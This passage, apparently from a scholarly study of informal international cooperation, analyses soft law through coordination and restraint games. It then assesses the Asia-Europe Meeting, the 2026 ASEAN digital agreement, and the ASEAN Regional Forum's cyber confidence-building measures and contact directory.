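X and Y each have to guess what the other will do. Let *q* be the probability X assigns to Y adopting A. X then gets 3*q* on average from adopting A and 2(1 − *q*) from adopting B, so it prefers A only if *q* is greater than 0.4. If X has heard that Y's suppliers favour B, it may put *q* at 0.3 and choose B, which gives it 1.4 on average, compared with 0.9 from A. If neither knows anything about the other's plans and each picks A with a probability of 0.4, they end up with incompatible formats 48 per cent of the time and get 1.2 each on average.

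Now suppose their ministers meet and announce that both will adopt A. The announcement is not binding, but X has no reason to suspect a lie, because Y would get 0 if it announced A and then adopted B. X will adopt A as long as the announcement raises *q* above 0.4. Y reasons the same way, so both adopt A and get 3. But in the restraint game, each state gains from the other's compliance whatever it plans to do itself, so even a state that plans to cheat has reason to promise restraint, and cheap talk is uninformative.

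A forum can also help if both states already use B. Neither will switch alone, because it would get 0 until the other followed, but they can agree on a date and switch together.

In game theory, a focal point is the choice that everyone expects everyone else to make. Guzman and Meyer (2010) argue in *International Soft Law* that any method of picking a focal point will produce compliance in simple coordination problems, and that states may use a non-binding text merely because it takes less paperwork. But they rank this as the least significant of their four explanations for soft law, and much of what governments negotiate is not simple coordination.

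### Why governments choose the weaker form

The lawyer Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal asked in 2000 why states so often settle for soft law when binding law makes promises more credible. In their account, law is harder the more strictly it binds, the more precise its wording, and the more power it gives a third party, such as a court, to interpret it. Governments can soften an agreement on any of the three.

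Soft agreements can be quicker to negotiate, because less depends on each word and parliaments may not have to approve the result. They also let governments keep more control over their own policy, which matters most when a court could otherwise rule against them. When nobody knows how a rule will work out, governments can try it in a soft agreement for a few years and find out who gains and who loses.

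Soft law can also lead to binding law through learning. Once governments have followed a rule for a while, they know which parts suit them, and a binding version looks less risky. Abbott and Snidal do not think this is inevitable. In their view, states see advantages in hard law but also want to keep control, so some subjects stay soft permanently. They also qualify the simple coordination game. A state may abandon a shared standard if it would gain enough from moving everyone to another, and binding law can then reassure the rest.

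Guzman and Meyer add a reason for choosing soft law that applies to restraint problems too. A state that breaks a binding promise loses reputation and may suffer retaliation, but its partner does not gain what the state loses, and retaliation hurts both. Harder law therefore deters more breaches but increases the two states' combined loss from each remaining breach, so states that expect some breaches may prefer a softer agreement.

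Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argues that leaders like informal agreements because they can make them quickly and quietly, without a public fight over ratification, and change them later. Treaties are slower. The United States and the Soviet Union spent eight years negotiating the limited nuclear test ban of 1963 and seven negotiating their 1979 missile treaty, which the US Senate never approved. Governments also use informal agreements for important matters. The oil exporters' group OPEC sets its production quotas informally so that it can adjust them when the market moves, although the quotas are central to its members' incomes.

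States have mostly avoided informal agreements in arms control. Lipson found only one major example in the history of US-Soviet arms control, the observance of the unratified 1979 SALT II treaty, which both sides continued past the date on which it would have expired. Otherwise the two governments always aimed for a full treaty, because a detailed public commitment makes a flagrant breach more politically damaging. This fits well with the view that forums help with coordination but not with restraint. The exception does little to weaken that view, since satellites let each side watch the other, President Reagan promised to comply only as long as the Soviets did, and the limits left plenty of room for growth.

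OPEC fits this view less well. Its members face a restraint problem, since each gains by pumping more than its quota while the others hold back, yet they chose an informal arrangement. The form governments choose is therefore poor evidence of the kind of problem they face. They may pick an informal text because the problem needs no enforcement, or because they do not want to be bound.

Vabulas (2011), in a conference paper written with Snidal that became a 2013 article, extended the argument from agreements to organisations. They ask why states work through informal bodies such as the G20 instead of formal ones. Sometimes the informal body complements a formal one. When governments are unsure what others want, or how the world is changing, they can use the informal body to look for a focal point at low risk, then act on it themselves or hand it to a formal organisation. In other cases the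 informal body replaces the formal one because governments want speed, flexibility, ambiguity or weaker enforcement.

Accounts like this one start from the problem and work out which institution would suit it. Roger (2016), in *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, challenges that approach and, as the title suggests, looks to states' preferences and power. If Roger is right, a strong state may get an informal forum because it dislikes constraints, even where the other members need a binding rule. The forum's weak enforcement would then suit the strong state without helping to solve the problem.

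### A binding digital agreement in Southeast Asia

On 14 November 2026, ministers of the eleven ASEAN states signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila. It sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. According to *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026), it is the group's first legally binding agreement devoted to the digital economy. It is due to enter into force 180 days after signing, in mid-May 2027.

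Voluntary texts laid the groundwork for the DEFA. *ASEAN Digital Initiatives*, by the Jakarta research institute ERIA, traces ASEAN's digital frameworks back to 1997. One of the later ones, the Digital Integration Framework, was a non-binding list of priorities. Its text (ASEAN, 2020) presents it as following several earlier plans, including a framework on personal data protection. Ministers adopted an action plan for it in 2019. ASEAN's *The Bandar Seri Begawan Roadmap* (2021) drew on these plans. It promoted model clauses for companies that send data across borders and voluntary guidelines on managing data, proposed a study of a wider digital framework by 2023, and scheduled work on adopting the DEFA for 2025.

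The negotiating mandate, which ASEAN (2023) published that September, is the clearest evidence of a link. It instructed negotiators to build on the Digital Integration Framework and to honour the roadmap's commitment to start talks. However, it does not show that the agreement would have failed without the voluntary texts. Singapore had already signed a binding digital agreement with Chile and New Zealand in 2020, so the idea was available elsewhere, and a study that ASEAN cited projected that the regional agreement would double the region's digital economy to $2 trillion by 2030.

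Much of the content is about coordination. A shop in Thailand can take payment from a Malaysian customer's phone only if the two payment systems connect. Under the roadmap, these links were to spread gradually, from at least two countries in 2021 to at least five in 2024. The DEFA also lets countries that are ready go ahead on particular projects while others join later, so the group does not have to move at the pace of "the slowest member", as Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, put it. Letting some countries go first works for payments because they gain from linking up even if the rest stay out, but it would work much worse for disarmament.

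Even so, the talks required more than choosing a focal point. The 2023 mandate set a target of finishing by the end of 2025, but issues were still unresolved in May 2026, when ministers told officials to settle them. ASEAN (2026) announced a deal at the end of that month. Governments that all want common rules may still disagree about whose rules to adopt and how far to let data leave the country.

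The case is also a limited guide to the forums in the chapters that follow. ASEAN is a single region with an existing treaty base: its members have had a legally binding charter since 2008 and, since 2019, a binding agreement on electronic commerce, which the DEFA replaces. Its voluntary frameworks therefore developed alongside binding law and fed into a body that could already make more of it. ASEM, the ARF and the G20 have no such base. It is also not yet clear how strict the DEFA's rules are, because its articles were still unpublished on 15 November, according to *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026) on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞.

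### Norms that mix the two problems

Critics of the conditional view object that real norms seldom involve only coordination or only restraint. Under one of the eleven cyber norms, states should report software vulnerabilities responsibly. They need a common way of reporting, which is a coordination problem. But the norm also requires restraint, because an intelligence service can use an unreported flaw to break into foreign computers. Each state therefore gains by keeping its best flaws secret while the others report theirs.

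Suppose that, in the format game, X and Y have agreed to use standard A for these reports, and that the choice between reporting and holding back then has the payoffs of the restraint game. The announcement still puts both states on standard A, but both then hold back. Each gets 2, which is better than the 0 from incompatible formats but worse than the 3 each would get if both reported everything.

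Governments may also misjudge which game their partner is playing. Verdier, in *The Dilemma of Informal Governance*, considers a state that has nothing to gain by cheating and a partner that always has something to gain. The first state risks being exploited indefinitely unless it can tell what kind of partner it has. In formal agreements, a government can signal good faith by taking on a burden up front, such as a hard ratification fight, or by accepting a commitment that would be damaging to break. Informal agreements are attractive because they avoid these burdens, but this also removes the signal.

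Defenders of the conditional view can reply that a forum can settle the coordination part of a mixed norm while something else handles the restraint part. Settling the coordination part may even make restraint easier. In the power-grid game, the penalty was just likely enough to deter violations when each step of the victim's response had an 80 per cent chance of success, but not at 75 per cent. If a common format for sharing evidence raised that chance from 75 to 80 per cent, a forum that agreed on the format would have made deterrence work without any power to punish.

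The reply is partly right, but a government that plans to attack has reason to keep the evidence rules vague, so the restraint problem reappears in the talks about evidence. The conditional view can also be made impossible to disprove by counting every success as coordination and every failure as restraint. To avoid this, researchers have to classify each norm before looking at the outcome, by asking whether a government would gain from secretly breaking it while the others kept it.

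### Where the three views part

The three views lead to different expectations on five questions, each of which the record of a particular forum can help to answer.

1. Do regular meetings move governments' positions closer together? Those who believe in socialisation expect members of a forum like ASEM to converge slowly, and more than similar states outside it. Sceptics expect no difference. On the conditional view, any movement should come mainly where members wanted a common choice and had not yet settled on one.
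2. Do governments use the measures they have agreed? The ARF's contact lists are a test. Sceptics expect the lists to gather dust, and believers in socialisation expect officials to get into the habit of using them. On the conditional view, officials will call about accidents and shared threats, but not when they suspect the government at the other end of the line.
3. Does a pledge restrain a government that would gain by breaking it? Here the conditional view sides with the sceptics. Both predict that the G20's promise on commercial cyber-espionage would change little unless penalties backed it, whereas believers in socialisation allow that the promise itself might come to matter.
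4. Does agreed wording last, and does it reach national policy? If sceptics are right, G20 language on data and AI survives only while powerful members like it. Believers in socialisation expect repetition to make it harder to drop. The conditional view implies that wording lasts where others have built on it, as with a shared definition that several countries have written into law.
5. Do unofficial talks reach official policy? Believers in socialisation expect people who attend Track 1.5 meetings to carry new ideas home, while sceptics expect ministries to take up only what they already wanted. On the conditional view, a technical fix should travel much more easily than a proposal to give up a useful weapon.

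## Do regular meetings bring positions closer? The Asia-Europe Meeting

ASEM is a good place to study the effect of regular talks because it can offer its members little else. It has no budget or secretariat, and the United States is not a member, so neither money nor American pressure inside the forum can explain a change in what members do.

### Counting meetings

The most detailed review of ASEM is Pelkmans and Hu's *Does ASEM work?* (2014), a short version of a study they wrote for the EU's foreign service and the European Commission. Both institutions help to run ASEM and so had an interest in the answer, although Pelkmans and Hu say the views are their own.

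Pelkmans and Hu reviewed statements from four summits between 2006 and 2012, foreign ministers' statements and the ASEM calendar, and interviewed officials. They found that the leaders had raised 52 distinct topics. Seventeen came up at every summit, including Afghanistan, climate change and the WTO, but none of the seventeen was about digital technology. Another 29 came up only once or twice.

They then looked for follow-ups, meaning activities in the ASEM calendar that a summit statement had specifically mentioned. They found 170 over about seven years, or roughly two a month. Of these, 100 were economic, 54 cultural or educational, and only 16 political. They also identified 30 series of regular meetings, seven of them for ministers. They concluded that ASEM "works reasonably well, once one accepts the ASEM of today".

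The result depends heavily on that condition. The count refutes the complaint that leaders announce things and then forget them, but most of what they announced was more meetings. A conference of labour ministers adds one to the total whether or not any ministry changes a rule afterwards, so the count measures activity, not convergence at any level. The list of summit topics comes closer to measuring convergence in words, because officials had to agree on the text. Pelkmans and Hu call this negotiation an opinion-forming process, which may be right, but they did not compare what governments thought before and after it. Their method could also miss real effects, because the calendar would not record a government using an ASEM conclusion to argue for something at the UN.

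The one clear failure is more informative than the 170 successes. ASEM's economic ministers stopped meeting after Rotterdam in 2005. Three of the four summits called for them to meet again, as did several foreign ministers' meetings, and Indonesia and India were each named as hosts. In 2013 foreign ministers were still encouraging an "early resumption", according to the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Most Asian members wanted the meeting, but the EU did not. Pelkmans and Hu suggest that the EU was negotiating trade deals with many of these countries separately and did not want its ministers to face them all together. Eight years of requests did not change the EU's position. The economic ministers finally met again in Seoul in 2017, by which time the EU had concluded or nearly concluded several of those deals.

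### Identity, norms and dialogue

Mathew Doidge, a political scientist in New Zealand, also thinks ASEM has been useful, but for different reasons. *ASEM's First Two Decades* (Doidge, 2019) recalls that the founders expected it to liberalise trade. Its model, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, had just begun to agree on trade concessions, and EU leaders asked for "concrete and substantial results". ASEM did not deliver them because members could not agree on enough, and without a secretariat to keep records, officials often repeated earlier discussions. Doidge concludes that ASEM's value came to lie in building shared identities, spreading norms and letting governments talk without committing themselves.

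The claim that regular meetings bring positions closer is about beliefs, so counting meetings isn't enough to support it. The evidence is partly officials' opinions and partly two policy changes.

One change was among the Asian governments themselves. To face a well-coordinated EU, ten of them had to agree on common positions before the first summit, and they kept up the practice afterwards. In December 1997 the leaders of ASEAN, China, Japan and South Korea held their first meeting as "ASEAN+3", which by 2019 had grown to around sixty regular forums. The timing is consistent with ASEM having contributed, and preparing for it gave these governments a practical reason to get used to working together. But Malaysia had proposed a similar group in 1990, the United States dropped its objections in 1996, and the Asian financial crisis of 1997 made regional cooperation urgent. ASEM probably made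 ASEAN+3 easier to set up, but the demand for it came from elsewhere.

The other change was China's entry into the WTO in 2001. ASEM's first summit committed members to open trade under WTO rules, and Doidge argues that the meetings gave Chinese officials practice in multilateral diplomacy. A European Commission official he cites thought the economic talks lost direction once China and Vietnam had joined the WTO. Joining was demanding, so it was more than an easy gesture. But China had applied in 1986, ten years before ASEM existed, and it wanted secure access to foreign markets. Taiwan, which is not in ASEM, joined within weeks of China. ASEM may have taught Chinese officials how to negotiate, but it probably did not make China want to join.

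Doidge describes ASEM's shift from trade results to dialogue as the forum discovering its role. A sceptic would say that members lowered their expectations to match what it delivered. New Zealand first hoped for trade liberalisation, but by the time it joined in 2010 its diplomats mainly wanted access to Asian and European leaders and a firmer place in Asia. A government can benefit from such access without changing its position on anything.

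People close to ASEM have complained for years that its dialogue lacks depth. *ASEM in its Tenth Year* (Japan Center for International Exchange, 2006), an evaluation requested by ASEM's foreign ministers, found the dialogue broad but not deep, with little beyond information sharing. It added that ASEM deferred to the UN and the WTO instead of shaping their agendas. *Asia-Europe Meeting* (Yeo, 2019) found that the dialogue had broadened but still not deepened, and that leaders often read from scripts. The two verdicts are not independent, since Yeo Lay Hwee also worked on the 2006 report. But meetings where people read from scripts are a poor setting for persuasion, however often they are held.

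### ASEM's record on technology

ASEM has dealt with technology from early on. Science ministers met at China's initiative after the 1998 summit, ICT ministers met in Hanoi in 2006, and the 2014 Milan summit chose sixteen areas for cooperation, including connectivity and information technology, according to ASEM InfoBoard's *2015 ASEM Symposium on Future of ASEM Discussion Paper* (2015). Three initiatives produced something specific enough to test.

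The Trans-Eurasia Information Network (TEIN) is the strongest case for ASEM. Leaders backed it at the Seoul summit in 2000, and a first link between French and South Korean research networks opened the following year. It grew into a set of high-speed connections between research and education institutions in Asia and Europe, which ASEM InfoBoard calls an ASEM initiative. From 2004 the European Commission paid most of the cost of extending it, and Asian partners paid a share. Members therefore went beyond statements and paid for a network that scientists used.

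ASEM does well on timing and cost, but less well in comparison with outsiders. At about the same time, the Commission was paying for similar research networks in Latin America and around the Mediterranean, so it might have paid for an Asian one without ASEM. But those regions also held regular talks with the EU, and perhaps such talks help officials find projects worth funding. The case shows fairly clearly that a forum can start a project when every participant gains from being connected, though here members had to give up only a modest sum of money.

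The statement on spam is much weaker evidence. In February 2005, at an ASEM conference on electronic commerce in London, governments agreed to act against spam at home, support work against it in international organisations, and involve industry. China issued anti-spam regulations in 2006, and Singapore passed an anti-spam law in 2007.

But the EU had adopted its own rules in 2002, and Singapore had begun consulting on a law in 2004. Australia and the United States passed laws in 2003 and New Zealand did in 2007, though none of them was in ASEM at the time. Spam was increasing in all these places, and that explains the laws better than the statement does. The laws also did not converge much. The EU and China required senders to get consent first, while Singapore let companies send marketing e-mail until the recipient objected. Cross-border cooperation was not a new idea either, since enforcement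 agencies from several countries had agreed in October 2004 on a plan for working together.

ASEM agreed on a definition of connectivity. The word had become popular in Asia and Europe for anything that links countries, and governments used it to mean different things. In 2016, leaders set up a group to define it, and foreign ministers adopted the group's definition in Myanmar in November 2017. The definition covers transport, energy, digital links, education, research, tourism, customs and investment, along with principles such as openness, transparency and financial viability.

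A shared definition can be valuable if people use it to make decisions, such as which projects qualify for a loan, but ASEM has no fund and approves no projects. The two largest sponsors of infrastructure between the regions, China and the EU, pursued separate programmes. China had been running its Belt and Road Initiative, which invests in foreign ports, railways and other projects, since 2013. In September 2018, a month before the next ASEM summit, the EU published its own strategy for connecting Europe and Asia, which Yeo reports some analysts saw as a reaction against the Chinese programme. ASEM members had agreed on a text, but it was so broad that the EU and China could both claim their programmes fit it while their policies moved further apart.

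The definition may have affected the language of later documents. Clingendael's *ASEM Connectivity Inventory*, partly funded by the EU, surveys the many events and texts on the subject. But a road, cable or loan contract that a government changed to meet the principles would be more useful evidence.

ASEM's digital work has had less continuity than its work on labour or culture. Pelkmans and Hu found that labour and culture had an established system of senior officials' meetings, while ICT did not, although its ministers sometimes met. Endorsing the eleven UN norms on cyber security would bring ASEM's members no closer together than it brings the ARF's, so ASEM would have to add something to them, such as a procedure for investigating attacks, which the UN text lacks. ASEM's leaders last held a summit a year before the release of ChatGPT made AI a regular subject for heads of government,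 so lower-level meetings have had to take up the new generation of models without instructions from a summit.

### Why the summits stopped

That last summit appears to be the one Cambodia hosted in November 2021, which was held online and a year late because of the pandemic. The European summit planned for 2023 did not take place.

The most likely reason is that Russia, an ASEM member, invaded Ukraine three months after the Cambodian summit. A European host would have had to either welcome the Russian president or foreign minister or exclude Russia from a forum that works by consensus and treats its members as equals, and most European leaders wanted to do neither.

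But the war cannot be the whole explanation. The G20 and the ASEAN Regional Forum also include Russia and its strongest critics, and their leaders or ministers kept meeting. Their hosts were Asian or otherwise outside the EU, which made it easier, and their members may have valued the meetings more. Yeo had warned in 2019 that few governments paid much attention to ASEM and that it could fade away. The low cost and lack of obligations that she thought had let it survive its members' quarrels also made it easy to do without.

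This counts against the idea that repeated contact builds trust. Russia had attended since 2010, but eleven years of ASEM meetings did not give either side enough reason to keep talking once they were at odds. However, the invasion is a single, extreme case, and officials in milder disputes may still find it useful to know their counterparts.

### What the statistics find

Evidence from one forum cannot settle a general question, so researchers have compared many organisations at once. The best-known test, *Intergovernmental Organizations, Socialization, and Member-State Interest Convergence* (Bearce and Bondanella, 2007), examined whether pairs of states that belonged to more of the same organisations developed more similar interests over time. It measured the similarity of their interests by how similarly they voted in the UN General Assembly.

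They found strong statistical support for convergence, both worldwide and in regional samples. The effect built up slowly, which fits socialisation better than the idea that members merely learn new facts about each other. The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but the states may not have moved far.

Two of their results suggest that ASEM is less likely to have a similar effect. The effect came from structured organisations, which have standing bodies and set procedures, while unstructured ones had no effect. It also weakened as the gap in power between the two states grew, and ASEM's members range from China and India to Malta and Luxembourg.

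Bondanella (2009), in *Intergovernmental Organizations and the Determinants of Member State Interest Convergence*, asked which features of an organisation bring its members' interests closer. She argued that officials need chances to exchange ideas, so she counted each organisation's internal bodies and identified those that covered more than two main issues. More interaction within an organisation was associated with more convergence, and states with cultural features in common converged more. States with similar political systems converged less, although she had expected the similarity to help. The same scholar later restated the theory in Taninchev (2015), *Intergovernmental Organizations, Interaction, and Member State Interest Convergence*.

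If contact is what matters, ASEM looks better than its lack of structure suggests, because it covers many subjects and has thirty series of regular meetings. But these meetings bring together different people on different subjects, often without a record of the last meeting. Bondanella also expected meetings of senior leaders to matter most, because leaders can change policy, and ASEM's leaders met for two days every two years.

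Neither test was specifically about informal forums. Roger and Rowan (2021), in *Analyzing international organizations*, point out that most researchers rely on a list of organisations founded by treaty. They compiled a second list of 260 informal ones, about 40 per cent of all active organisations by 2010, and used it to repeat three earlier studies. One was Brian Greenhill's 2010 study of whether governments treat their own citizens better when the other members of their organisations have good human rights records. Roger and Rowan found that governments do, in informal organisations as well as formal ones. The data cover 137 countries from 1981 to 2004 and score each country's use of torture, political killing, political imprisonment and disappearances.

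The effects are modest. When the other members of a country's informal bodies had a record one standard deviation (a measure of spread) better, the country's own score was a seventh of a standard deviation better. For formal bodies the figure was a ninth, and the difference is too small to show that informal bodies work better. If one standard deviation were two points on the scale, a seventh of it would be less than a third of a point. The model accounts for the previous year's score, so small yearly gains might add up.

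This is the best statistical evidence in favour of informal forums, partly because it concerns conduct and not only words. The selection problem remains, because a government that has already decided to improve may then join forums whose members behave better. Roger and Rowan also found that countries that had recently become more democratic joined a larger number of formal organisations than stable autocracies did, by an estimated 0.31 or so, but hardly any more informal ones, at 0.03. That eases the worry a little, although the figures do not show which bodies the new democracies chose.

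Bearce and Bondanella found no effect for unstructured organisations, while Roger and Rowan found one for informal organisations, but the two categories differ. An informal body in Roger and Rowan's sense only lacks a founding treaty and may have a large staff, as the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe does. An unstructured body lacks institutional machinery such as staff. ASEM lacks both a treaty and this machinery, so the effect Roger and Rowan found may come mostly from organisations with much more structure. The outcomes differ too, and how a government treats its prisoners is a poor predictor of how it will vote at the UN or use its hackers.

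### The trouble with counting UN votes

UN votes are a convenient measure because nearly every state votes on the same questions each year. The usual index runs from −1, for states that always oppose each other, to 1, for states that always agree. A simple version gives each vote a distance of 0 if two states agree, 1 if only one abstains, and 2 if one votes yes and the other no. The index is 1 minus twice the ratio of the total distance to the largest possible total.

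Suppose two states always agree on trade and always disagree on the Middle East. In one year the Assembly votes on eight trade resolutions and two on the Middle East. The total distance is 4 out of a possible 20, and the index is 0.6. The next year it votes on five of each. The distance is now 10 out of 20, and the index falls to 0 because the agenda changed, although neither government changed its position. Comparing the pair with other pairs in the same year removes some of this problem, but not all of it, because a new agenda does not affect every pair equally.

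Votes also reflect both interests and pressure. EU members coordinate their votes, and poorer states may vote with a donor to protect their aid. Much of the Assembly's business never reaches a vote, including the resolution that welcomed the cyber norms, so the index does not cover it. Because votes are statements, even perfect agreement in the Assembly would show convergence only in what states say.

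Some later researchers have analysed governments' speeches, which states do not coordinate with each other, in the General Assembly's annual debate. By that measure, EU membership does bring preferences closer together, even after allowing for the pressure and rewards that come with it. But the EU has courts, a large budget and binding law, so this is weak evidence about a forum with none of them. The selection problem also remains, because similar states are more likely to join the same organisations.

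ASEM's history offers a way around this. India, Mongolia and Pakistan joined about a decade after China and Japan, and Nepal and Sri Lanka never joined. Researchers could compare each country's speeches with European ones for several years before and after it joined, on subjects ASEM discussed and subjects it did not. If a country had been moving towards European positions for years before it joined, that would be a case of selection. If it began to move only after joining, and only on subjects ASEM discussed, that would be hard to explain by selection.

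## Do agreed confidence measures get used? The ASEAN Regional Forum

ASEM's members agreed mostly on texts and further meetings. Ministers in the ARF have also agreed on measures that officials are meant to use, such as a list of people to call about a cyber incident. A list is easier to judge than a dialogue because someone can check whether the numbers work and whether anyone has called them.

### Still at the first stage

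In 1995 China objected to "conflict resolution" as the name of the ARF's final stage, and ministers softened it to "elaboration of approaches to conflicts". They took until 2001 to agree on a definition of preventive diplomacy, the preceding stage, in which governments try to keep disputes from turning violent. The definition covers only disputes between states and requires the consent of every state directly involved. Ministers adopted a work plan for preventive diplomacy in 2011.

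In July 2026 ministers wrote in the ASEAN Regional Forum's *ARF Manila Plan of Action (2026–2036)* (2026) that confidence building "would continue to be the main task". Viet Nam's foreign minister urged the same meeting to move on from "reactive dialogue", according to VOV's *ASEAN Regional Forum adopts Manila Plan of Action for 2026–2036* (2026). All 18 activities that the chair's statement from ASEAN lists for the preceding year were meetings, workshops or training courses. Jones and Smith criticised ASEAN for the same pattern of meetings leading to more meetings.

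Governments have gone outside the ARF when they needed preventive diplomacy. Thailand and Cambodia, both ARF participants, fought on their border in July 2025, two weeks after the forum's ministers had met in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia's prime minister hosted the ceasefire talks as that year's chair of ASEAN, and the ARF played no visible part.

### What changed in Beijing

The best evidence that the ARF has changed anyone is Johnston's study of China in the 1990s, which drew on interviews and the writings of Chinese officials and analysts. When the forum began, Chinese officials suspected that the United States would use it to gang up on China, and they preferred to deal with their neighbours one at a time. They objected even to the phrase "working group", so the ARF calls these groups "inter-sessional support groups". By March 1997 China was co-hosting one of them in Beijing. Its diplomats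 had begun to promote a "new security concept" that borrowed much of the language of cooperative security, and in 1998 the government published its first full defence white paper.

China's foreign ministry at first left the ARF to a general office in its Asian department. As the work grew, the ministry created a division for regional cooperation, and a small group of officials and academics came to specialise in the field. Johnston found that these people were the forum's strongest defenders in Beijing.

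Johnston considered several other explanations for China's participation. The other members had no rewards to offer China for taking part and did not threaten to punish it for staying away. China had not come to feel safer either. In March 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan, and in April it and Japan announced a stronger alliance. He also asked whether Chinese officials were insincere, but the arguments they made to colleagues at home count against that.

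Two doubts remain. First, the American moves of 1996 gave China a new reason to like the ARF, because it objected to American alliances and could gain from promoting an alternative. Chinese officials did use the new security concept to criticise alliances. Second, the specialists may have been enthusiastic before they were posted, since a ministry that wants a forum to go well will send people who believe in it. Johnston's evidence is stronger for the persuasion of a few dozen people than for the persuasion of a whole government.

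China remained willing to take part. It signed ASEAN's non-aggression treaty in 2003 and hosted the ARF's first Security Policy Conference in 2004. In November 2025 it hosted ARF training on ferry safety, and it will take turns co-chairing the forum's maritime security meetings until 2029. It published defence white papers every two years until 2010 and less regularly after that.

Restraint at sea did not last. From late 2013 China built military bases on reefs in the South China Sea, and in 2016 it rejected an international tribunal's ruling against its claims there. ASEAN and China agreed in 2002 to work towards a code of conduct for the area, and in July 2026 the ARF's ministers still hoped for one by the end of the year. China's ARF diplomats could change how it behaved in meetings, but its leaders made the decisions about the reefs themselves.

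### The cyber work plan

ARF ministers first called for confidence-building measures on cyber security in 2012 and adopted a work plan in 2015. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025), a study for the Berlin think tank interface, examines what happened to this plan and to similar plans in five other organisations. The ARF plan lists possible activities, each of which must be sponsored by at least one ASEAN state and one state from outside ASEAN. The proposal then needs consensus in a study group, a yearly meeting on ICT security, a support group on confidence building, a meeting of senior officials, and finally among the ministers.

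The study group began work in 2017 and has met twice a year. In 2018 sponsors brought it five proposals, most of which led to little, according to Pleil.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Directory of contacts | Malaysia, Australia | 20 of 27 participants listed by 2024 |
| Sharing of laws and strategies | Japan, the Philippines | Presentations at meetings |
| Protecting critical infrastructure, with a procedure for consultations | Singapore, EU | Workshops in 2021 and 2024, no recorded consultation |
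| Emergency responses to incidents | China, later Cambodia and Singapore | One workshop in 2020, with 45 people from 15 participants |
| Writing national cyber strategies | Singapore, later Canada | One workshop in 2019, none on the subject since |

The ASEAN Regional Forum's *Co-Chairs' Summary Report of the 2nd ARF ISM on ICTs Security* (2019) calls the sharing of national strategies a success that showed confidence among the participants. Seven governments, including those of China, Russia and the United States, had described their policies. But the Australian, Canadian, Chinese, Japanese and American strategies were already public, so sharing them revealed no secrets. One delegation at the same meeting questioned whether officials should call these activities confidence-building measures at all.

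Many proposals stalled. Russia wanted a common dictionary of cyber terms, but Australia and the United States preferred that each state explain its own terms. In April 2024 Australia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand proposed a workshop on an online tool for states to assess how well they were carrying out the UN norms. Russia objected that this stretched the norms too far, according to the ASEAN Regional Forum's *Co-Chairs' Summary Report of the 6th ARF ISM on ICTs Security* (2024). Pleil attributes most of these blockages to geopolitical tension and finds that the ARF held only one or two cyber workshops a year, though it held three in 2025–26.

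### A list of people to call

The directory has outlasted the other proposals. Malaysia and Australia developed it from a workshop they ran in 2014, where officials rehearsed a crisis and found that a list of contacts would help. Their 2018 proposal asked each government to name contacts among its diplomats, technical teams, police or security officials. In March 2019 the other participants supported it in principle, on the understanding that joining was voluntary, though some delegates still had to check with their governments. About half of the participants had named contacts by 2020, and 20 had by April 2024.

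Under the procedure, an official calls or emails the contact in the other country, gives a name and affiliation, describes the incident, asks for information, and suggests a channel for further talks. The contact replies at once if possible, or otherwise estimates when a reply will come. The contact's government decides what to disclose.

The list is a file that the sponsors recheck and send out at each study group meeting. By April 2024 they had also tested the working-level contacts and judged the list to be in good working order, though the co-chairs' report does not give the share who replied. They had yet to test the senior contacts, whom officials are supposed to call when an incident could threaten regional security. In the Manila plan, ministers asked for the list to be updated and tested every year, with the results reported to the meeting on ICT security. This is one of the few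 requests in the plan's cyber section that anyone could later check was met.

The seven participants without contacts in 2024 may matter more than the twenty with them. The co-chairs did not name the seven, but North Korea did not attend the 2019 or 2024 meeting, even by video. It may be the government that other participants would most need to ask about an attack like WannaCry, which China's proposal on emergency responses used as its example. That 2017 attack infected more than 200,000 computers in 156 countries, and the United States and others blamed it on North Korea.

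Nobody has published a case of an official using the ARF directory in a real incident. Pleil's finding is firmer for the consultation procedure that Singapore and the EU designed to run through the same contacts. Pleil found no record that anyone had used it. Under this procedure, a government that suspects another participant of attacking its critical infrastructure sends a notice without assigning blame. The recipient should acknowledge it, ideally within 48 hours, and the two can then agree on talks, with a mediator if they like. The procedure comes closer to preventive diplomacy than any of the forum's other cyber work.

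This silence is weak evidence, because a government that made such a call would have good reason to keep quiet about it. *Operationalizing a Directory of Points of Contact for Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Dominioni, 2023) examined ten other directories, on subjects from cybercrime to biological weapons, and found that the offices running them often had no data on whether members used them. Their most common complaint was out-of-date contact details. The ARF has no office that runs its directory, so upkeep depends on Malaysia and Australia. They could settle much of the argument about whether the directory is used by publishing a yearly count of enquiries, with no names or details.

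Directories do get used elsewhere. Germany told other governments that it had shared more information about major cyber incidents through the contact network of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) since May 2022, because of rising tension in Europe. This fits the conditional view that officials use such channels for common threats, since sending a warning is much easier than asking a suspected attacker to explain itself.

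Rivals will talk, though, when both want to end a conflict. In May 2025, after four days of fighting, Pakistan's director of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart and the two agreed to stop. The two armies already used that phone line routinely, and neither could deny that it was fighting. In a cyber incident the suspect usually denies involvement, which would also be a problem for any US-China channel for AI incidents.

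### Two other directories

Some ARF participants can also use the contact list of the ADMM-Plus, which brings together the defence ministers of ASEAN and eight partners, including the United States, China and Russia. New Zealand told the ARF's meeting in March 2019 that this list already had 32 contacts from 16 of the 18 countries then in the group. The ARF was still waiting for capitals to reply about its own list. The defence ministers had an easier task because their group had fewer countries, involved only one kind of ministry, and did not include North Korea or Pakistan. The count shows that they could fill a list quickly, but not that anyone on it would answer.

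Governments at the United Nations took longer still. A UN expert group raised the idea of national contacts in 2013, and another proposed a directory in 2015. UN members agreed in 2022 to create one and launched it in May 2024, with contacts from 92 states. Dominioni (2026) traces the negotiations in *Confidence-building measures* and finds that the directory succeeded because it was modest. Once delegates had agreed on it, they could discuss tests and exercises as ways of making it work, although they had resisted similar ideas earlier. They were much less receptive to anything they thought intrusive, such as compulsory message templates or disclosure of cyber capabilities.

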